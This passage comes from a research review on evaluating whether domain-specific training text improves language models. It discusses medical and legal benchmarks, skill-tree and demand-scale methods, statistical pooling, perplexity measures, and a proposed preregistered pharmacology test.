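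On the physicians' own questions, OpenEvidence won more accuracy comparisons than it lost, by a margin of 24.7 percentage points. On a smaller set of questions from HealthBench, it led by 14.1 points, so the HealthBench result had the same winner but understated its lead. The company that makes OpenEvidence sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. The tool also led among physicians without accounts, but by less.

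However, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a study whose title reports that general-purpose models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, and a reply arguing that limited benchmarks restrict what can be concluded. As recently as October 2025, *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) noted a lack of conclusive evidence that specialised medical models consistently beat general ones in everyday practice.

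Feng and colleagues have supplied some evidence for one specialised tool, OpenEvidence. It is a finished product that its makers have tuned for clinicians, and the researchers attribute its lead to engineering and customisation in general. A developer therefore could not infer that adding medical text to a training mixture would have a similar effect.

Feng and colleagues gave the same comparisons to the three general models, which provides some evidence of how much to trust language models as judges. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about the best system but ordered the others differently. The average correlation between their rankings and the physicians' ranged from −0.20 to 0.47, though these figures are rough because there were only four systems to rank. Still, the German studies relied entirely on such judges to compare written answers, so their results on answer quality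 need confirmation from doctors.

### Law and finance

There is less evidence from law and finance. Doll and colleagues review a 2025 study in which Malaquias Junior and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. For the same computing budget, the specialised models did better than the general ones at every size, and their advantage grew with size.

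That is encouraging for developers of legal and accounting models, but the measure was perplexity on multiple-choice questions. Perplexity can improve while a model still chooses the wrong options, so the result is less direct evidence about professional work than an ordinary exam score. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also used exam-style questions in their study of reasoning examples, in which removing finance examples lowered economics scores.

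Some older work is closer to practice. Jeong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xiao and colleagues as an example of domain training that improved the prediction of legal judgments. That task uses real legal material and has a checkable outcome. But a lawyer advising a client has to do more than predict a ruling from a complete set of facts.

Legal and financial work presents obstacles similar to those found in medicine. A client may not mention an earlier agreement that changes the case, much as participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms. A company's filings can be far longer than any exam question. One missed deadline or overlooked debt can do more harm than many clumsy sentences.

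A developer could modify the design that Jeong and colleagues used for clinical notes. The adapted model and its base model would answer exam questions and questions about real contracts or company accounts, each with the prompt that works best for it. A gain on the exam questions alone would suggest that the model had learned what examiners ask about from the new text but had become little better at reading documents. In a full test, professionals would also judge finished work, such as a draft contract.

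### Predicting across models and predicting the effect of data

The best evidence that exam scores help in choosing a model comes from comparisons between models of very different ability. In the April 2026 study by Doll and colleagues, both 24-billion-parameter models scored higher on the exams than every 7-billion-parameter model, and the judge overwhelmingly preferred their written answers too. Among the original 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 beat Mistral on both measures.

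Some evidence also indicates that domain training can improve performance on applied tasks. According to Jeong and colleagues, earlier medical models such as BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, which analyse text but do not write it, did better than general models at tasks like finding medical concepts in patient reports. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that all models did worse on clinical tasks than on standard machine-learning tests, but that performance dropped less for medical models than for general models of the same size and architecture. This suggests that medical training helped the models to adapt, although a smaller drop does not necessarily mean a higher final score.

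None of this guarantees that an exam gain from a particular dataset will carry over. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a model's exam score and its work score are

E = g + k and W = g + s,

where g is general ability, k is knowledge that only the exam rewards, and s is skill that only the work requires. Suppose also that the three are unrelated and that, across models, they have standard deviations of 10, 3 and 5 points. The correlation between exam and work scores is then

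10² / √((10² + 3²)(10² + 5²)) = 100 / √(109 × 125) ≈ 0.86.

With a correlation that high, the exam is a very useful guide for choosing between models, but an exam gain alone doesn't show how much new data has improved performance at work. If the data raised the exam score by 5 points, the true gain at work would be 5 points if the data raised g and zero if it raised only k. Across models, each extra exam point goes with 100/109, or about 0.92, extra points at work, so using that relation would predict a gain of 4.6 points in either case.

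Real data will usually fall between these extremes, since much of the knowledge that exams test is also useful at work. To find out how much of the gain carries over, researchers would have to train models on several different datasets, each with a matched control, and measure the gain on both the exam and the applied task. If the datasets that produced the largest exam gains also produced the largest gains on the applied task, developers could use the exam to choose between datasets.

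The November 2026 study comes closest to this. It reported both exam and HealthBench scores for eight models, but all eight trained on the same text and there was no matched control. In the April study, training on medical text raised exam scores by 3 points, but the judge found that the answers had become worse. The same exams had correctly ranked the 24-billion-parameter models above the smaller ones, with a gap of nearly 13 points between the original Mistral Small and the original Qwen2.5.

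## Measuring a domain more finely

MMLU has no pharmacology subject, so a developer who adds text about medicines to a data mixture could look for the effect in the "other" category, in the 1,505 health questions, or only in the questions about drugs. A smaller set of questions matches the new text more closely, but its score varies more by chance.

Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of the health questions are about drugs, and that the new text raises accuracy on those by 10 points and changes nothing else. If the model and its matched control differ on 20% of the questions, the expected results are:

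| Score | Questions | Gain | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug questions | 150 | 10.0 points | 3.7 points | 2.7 |
| All health questions | 1,505 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| "Other" | 3,107 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

This gain would be detectable only on the drug questions. If the text instead improved the model by 3 points on every question, the rise would be 3.7 standard errors in "other" but only 0.8 on the drug questions. A rise is as easy to detect in the health total as on the drug questions once the remaining health questions gain about a quarter as much as the drug questions. At that point, though, about two-thirds of the rise in the total comes from questions that aren't about drugs.

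Narrow scores therefore isolate a domain better than broad scores do, but they are noisier. Developers can gather more evidence about a narrow domain by writing new questions for it, finding suitable ones in existing benchmarks, using results from related subjects, or measuring how well the model predicts text from the domain.

### Starting from the work

Bodies that license professionals usually begin with a task analysis. They ask practitioners which tasks they do, how often they do them and how much harm a mistake would cause. From the answers they draw up a test blueprint, a table that sets each task's share of the questions before anyone writes one. A simple rule is to weight each task by its frequency f times the harm h of an error:

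wᵢ = fᵢhᵢ / (f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + … + f_K h_K),

where K is the number of tasks. This is an invented blueprint for clinical pharmacology, with invented gains from new training text in the last column:

| Task | Share of decisions | Harm of an error (1–5) | Share of the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a drug for a common condition | 50% | 1 | 25% | +8 points |
| Adjusting a dose for age, kidneys or liver | 25% | 2 | 25% | +4 |
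| Checking for dangerous interactions | 20% | 4 | 40% | −6 |
| Recognising a serious adverse reaction | 5% | 4 | 10% | 0 |

Weighting the tasks by frequency alone gives an average gain of 3.8 points. The blueprint's weights give a gain of 0.6 points, because the model has become worse at spotting interactions. Developers should therefore settle the weights before training. If experts propose weights so different that the average changes sign, reporting each task separately is better.

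Specialists then write or select questions for each row. Rows that are hard to fill are a warning sign, because a test built from whatever questions are available will mostly cover what published exams already cover. Those exams may have plenty of questions on how a drug works but few on adjusting a dose from an untidy record. The main constraint is expert time. If writing and checking a question takes 45 minutes, 1,000 questions take 750 hours.

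A blueprint gives the best assurance that the questions cover the work, but they can still present tasks differently from how they arise on the job. For example, a question about adjusting a dose usually supplies the kidney test result that a pharmacist would have to look for.

### Sorting existing questions into a tree

Benchmarks already contain many questions on narrow topics, under broader labels. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, sort them by the skill that each one requires:

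1. A language model describes the skill needed for each question, leaving out the question's specific content.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the questions into groups with similar descriptions, then splits each group again until every question stands alone. At each split it tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates them best.
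4. Starting from the single questions and working upwards, a language model summarises the skills in each group.

The result is a tree of skills, from broad to very specific, with an accuracy score for each. These scores can show differences that a single mathematics score would not show. On MATH, a set of competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that uses trigonometry.

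To list a model's weaknesses, the program moves down from the top of the tree. At each branch, it tests whether the model's accuracy is below a chosen threshold by more than chance would explain. It reports the branch only if accuracy is also this low on every sizeable branch directly beneath it. The list for a model that is good at basic arithmetic operations but poor at abstract algebra therefore includes "abstract algebra" rather than "algebra".

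Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods in three ways. On new questions, models scored lower in the areas EvalTree had listed as weaknesses than in those the other methods had listed. The researchers also made up results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree usually identified those weaknesses more accurately than the other methods did. Finally, they generated training data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had listed for a model. On MATH, this data raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as the same amount of data aimed at the benchmark's overall skill.

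The training experiment is the most relevant to data mixtures because it suggests that fine labels can guide the choice of data better than broad ones. But Zeng and colleagues measured the gain on the same benchmark they had used to find the weaknesses, so it may not extend to mathematics outside that benchmark. The method needs fairly little language-model use. The two earlier methods needed about 8 and 20 times as much to list 20 weaknesses on MATH.

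A developer could use the tree to look for gains by comparing the new model with its control at each branch. The tree depends only on the wording of the questions, so the developer can build it before training. Testing many branches produces false alarms, and Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this. A developer who tests 200 branches at the 5% level would get about ten false alarms on average even if the data changed nothing. It is safer to look for promising branches with half of the questions and test them on the other half.

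A surprising result on a branch can also reveal a fault in the scoring. The researchers built a tree for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on a branch about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of that branch's requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied with them. Developers should therefore read a branch's questions and some of the answers before claiming a gain or loss on it.

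### Rating what each question demands

A tree groups similar questions but doesn't put them on a common scale of difficulty. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover knowledge of broad fields. The last two record how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person. A written guide describes each level and gives three examples.

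The researchers had GPT-4o apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. As a check, five people rated a sample. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement was 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the ratings the people settled on after discussion.

The researchers then estimate each model's ability on a scale from its own answers. For each level of the scale, they keep only the questions that make no higher demand on any other scale, so that a wrong answer is more likely to reflect a lack of the ability being measured. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rates across levels. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it would get half the questions right.

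In an earlier version of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama-3.1-405B, which has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used to measure this ability correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Ability scores therefore make it easier to compare models that have answered question sets of different difficulty.

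To validate the scales, Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They evaluated the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The ratings averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the questions' text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. The ratings therefore help predict success beyond a single benchmark, though they are least accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks, the closest of the three cases to new work.

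Researchers can also use the scales to check a benchmark before using it. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions' ratings on that scale average at least 2 and have a standard deviation of at least 1. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, reported in a 2026 article that MMLU-Pro passes for only 17% of the abilities it is meant to measure. MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations, passes for none. Its questions vary instead in how much attention a model needs to find the relevant facts, so a model could score higher by reading more carefully without getting better at calculating doses.

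The result for MMLU-Pro is too harsh. The benchmark covers 14 disciplines, so many of its questions need no knowledge of natural science, for example, and their zeros lower its average on that scale. Its physics questions may still test physics well. Developers should apply the criterion to the questions they plan to use rather than to the whole benchmark.

The existing knowledge scales are too coarse for pharmacology. Medicine shares the "applied sciences" scale with law, business, education, agriculture and most engineering, so a developer would have to write a pharmacology scale and check it against human ratings. The general scales are more immediately useful for choosing comparison questions, such as law questions that require as much reading and reasoning as the drug questions. They could also help link questions to job tasks, because they grew out of a scheme by Tolan and colleagues,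 who recorded which of 14 abilities people need for tasks in worker surveys and occupational databases.

When a language model rates text on several scales, it can fail to keep them distinct. In *DETECT*, a 2025 study of simplified German texts, language models rated how simple each text was and how well it preserved the original meaning. The study reports a correlation above 0.8 between the models' two ratings, compared with 0.25 for human raters. A developer should therefore check whether a model's ratings agree with people's on each scale and whether the scales are as distinct in the model's ratings as in people's.

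### Why wording is a poor guide to difficulty

Computing features of the text with a fixed program would take less work than rating every question. Paquin and Jain propose this for new benchmarks, using their nine measures of wording to give separate scores for fact retrieval and reasoning.

Across all of MMLU, however, the nine measures explain only 3.6% of the variation in how difficult questions are for models. A small language model that encodes the question and its options explains about 13%, and a question's subject alone explains about 14%. These methods can't predict most of the variation in difficulty from the text of the questions.

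Selecting hard reasoning questions with these measures would therefore bring in many of ordinary difficulty. Testing the questions on models outside the experiment is a much better way to measure how hard they are. Zhou and colleagues made stronger predictions, but their 20 benchmarks range from tests on which GPT-4o scores almost 99% to olympiad mathematics. Predicting success across such a range is easier than explaining differences within MMLU.

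### Borrowing information from other subjects

If a model gets 55 of 100 questions right in a small subject but does very well in every related one, it was probably a little unlucky. Xie and colleagues use this idea to make subject scores more accurate. They apply the two-parameter IRT formula with a separate ability for each model in each subject. They then look for the abilities, question difficulties and discriminations that minimise

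misfit to the answers + λ × (sin φ₁ + sin φ₂ + … + sin φ_T),

where T is the number of subjects. The angle φₜ measures how far the pattern of abilities in subject t departs from one shared ability. It is zero if the subject separates the models exactly as the shared ability does.

λ controls how strongly each subject's ability estimate is pulled towards the shared ability. At zero, each subject is estimated separately, and at a very high value, all subjects get the same estimate. The researchers choose λ by cross-validation, hiding some of the answers and picking the value that best predicts them.

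They tested the method on simulated data, where the true abilities are known, with 100 models and 18 subjects of 50 to 100 questions each. The joint estimates were substantially closer to the truth than separate ones, however much the subjects differed. Assuming a single ability across all subjects worked as well as joint estimation when the subjects were very similar, but clearly worse when they weren't. These simulations are the direct evidence of better accuracy, because the models' true abilities on MMLU are unknown.

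In a study of training data, the method can remove the gain the developer is looking for. In the MMLU results, the sine for clinical knowledge is 0.001, so a model's estimated ability in that subject is almost identical to its general ability. The sine for college mathematics is 0.749, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66 with general ability. The penalty encourages subjects to merge completely with general ability, unless their answers give strong evidence against it, because the sine grows in proportion to the angle even when the angle is tiny.

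Suppose that pharmacology text raises accuracy on 100 drug questions by 10 points and has no other effect. A few models then do better on drug questions than their other scores would predict, and the penalty reduces such departures. If the final estimate weights the drug answers by 0.2 and everything else by 0.8, the 10-point gain will appear as 2 points.

The number of models matters too. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the error limit for a subject estimated alone depends on the number of models or the number of questions in the subject, whichever is smaller. With 12 models and 100 questions per subject, the limit depends on the number of models, and under the theory pooling isn't guaranteed to help.

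Adding thousands of leaderboard models would help estimate the questions' difficulty. But those models would largely determine the estimate of how closely scores on drug questions follow scores in other subjects, and few of them have been trained on extra pharmacology text. The ADeLe Team raise a similar objection to statistical methods that derive abilities from a pool of models. Such methods won't detect an ability that nearly all the models have or nearly all lack.

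A developer can test for excessive shrinkage by changing enough of a control model's wrong drug answers to right ones to add 10 points to its score, then running the scoring again. If the joint estimate rises by only 2 points, the method is unsuitable for the study. Either way, the developer should publish the unpooled gain beside the joint estimate. Joint scoring is better suited to describing many finished models, where the aim is to reduce error across all subjects, than to detecting an unusual change in one subject.

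### Predicting unseen text from the domain

Instead of asking questions, a developer can measure how well the model predicts text that it has not seen. A common measure is

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / B,

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, N is the number of tokens and B is the length of the text in bytes. A lower figure is better. Dividing by bytes makes the measure comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

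The developer needs recent documents from the domain that are not in the training text, and similar collections from other fields for comparison. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) offers a template, with 11 collections, including biomedical questions and answers, news, computer code and judgments on human rights. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, so the cost is low.

Perplexity and bits per byte draw some evidence from every token, which makes them attractive for proxy models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that they are often more reliable than accuracy on a single task, which varies considerably between checkpoints, particularly in small models.

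However, a reliable measure of prediction may be a poor measure of knowledge. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews earlier research that found that models with the same loss (average prediction error) have the same abilities if they were pretrained on the same data. In a study of data mixtures, the models are pretrained on different data, so this result doesn't apply.

An experiment in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) shows the problem. The researchers trained copies of GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, on six sets of text, some about artificial intelligence or closely related topics and others about materials science or culture. The models trained on related text ranked higher on a benchmark about artificial intelligence, as expected, but perplexity did not follow the expected pattern.

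One likely reason is that facts make up a small part of most text. Suppose five of the 1,000 tokens in a passage about a drug state doses. If one model learns the doses, and each of those five tokens becomes 3 bits easier to predict, its total loss on the passage falls by 15 bits. If another model learns only the style of drug leaflets, and each of the other 995 tokens becomes 0.05 bits easier, its total loss falls by about 50 bits, so it would look better although it knows nothing new about doses.

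A single loss figure can also fail to show which skill has changed. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested methods of compressing financial language models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the compressed models correctly for classification tasks but not for questions that involve numbers. One method preserved much of the classification performance, but numerical performance largely collapsed. This is only indirect evidence about pharmacology, because the text was general and the models differed in compression, not training data, but prescribing also relies heavily on numbers. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found little correlation between training loss and the ability to use long texts, which a model needs to read a patient's full record.

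Developers can make the measure more specific by scoring only the text of correct answers, as Wettig and colleagues did with their proxies. They can also pair each true passage about a drug with a copy that gives a wrong dose, and count how often the model assigns the true one a higher probability. If a model's loss falls on drug text but it does no better on these pairs, it has probably learned more about the style of the text than about drugs.

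### A test for clinical pharmacology

Take the claim that new text improves a model's clinical pharmacology more than its other knowledge, and makes it better at reviewing patients' medicines. Before training, the developer publishes a plan like this:

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Training | Three models with the pharmacology text and three matched controls, each with its own seed |
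| Control text | Equally well-edited reference text on subjects outside the test, such as geology and music |
| Main questions | 1,000 new questions that follow the blueprint, with short written answers |
| Unrelated domains | 1,000 new questions each on contract law, accounting and European history, in the same format |
| Neighbouring domain | 500 new questions on anatomy and surgery |
| Practice | The same short-answer exercises for all six models, from fields outside the test |
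| Applied task | Reviewing the medicines in 300 patient records |

The control text is similar in quality to the pharmacology text it replaces, because using poor web pages instead would make the pharmacology text look better than it is. Pharmacists write the main questions after the developer has collected the training text, and without seeing it. A typical answer is the name of a drug or a dose, which a program can check against an agreed list. The developer tries the questions for the unrelated domains on an older model, and keeps the sets on which that model scores about as well as it does on the drug questions. Bits per byte on drug text may help the developer choose a mixture beforehand, but it doesn't count as evidence for the claim.

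The main result is the gain in pharmacology minus the average gain in the three unrelated domains. If the models with and without the text differ on 20% of the questions, and a new seed typically shifts each score by 1 point, this result has a standard error of about 2 points and a 95% confidence interval of ±3.9 points.

The developer decides in advance that 6 points is the smallest advantage worth claiming. An interval entirely above zero supports a domain-specific gain, and one entirely below 6 points counts against the claim. Any other result is inconclusive. With a true advantage of 6 points, the result would support the claim about 85% of the time, and with no true advantage it would count against the claim about as often. To be equally reliable with a threshold of 3 points, the developer would need about four times as many questions and training runs.

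If scores in neighbouring subjects such as anatomy and surgery improve as much as those in pharmacology, the developer should claim a gain in medicine, not just pharmacology. The developer also asks the main questions a second time with four options listed. A gain that appears only in this multiple-choice version would suggest better exam technique.

For the applied task, each model receives a patient record of several pages, identifies problems with the patient's medicines and recommends changes. Each model in the three pairs reviews 100 records. Two pharmacists, who don't know which model wrote which review, each mark every review against a list of problems agreed beforehand. That makes 1,200 markings, or 200 hours at ten minutes each.

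The measure is the share of records in which the model finds every serious problem. With 300 records, an 80% chance of detecting a gain requires a true gain of at least about 7 points, before allowing for differences between seeds. If scores improve on the questions but not on the reviews, the developer can claim better knowledge of pharmacology but not better medication reviews.

The pharmacists also count dangerous recommendations. A clear increase would be evidence against the claim that reviews improved, even if the models found more problems. A low count would be only somewhat reassuring, because a model that made no dangerous recommendations in 300 reviews could still make them in up to about 1% of cases.
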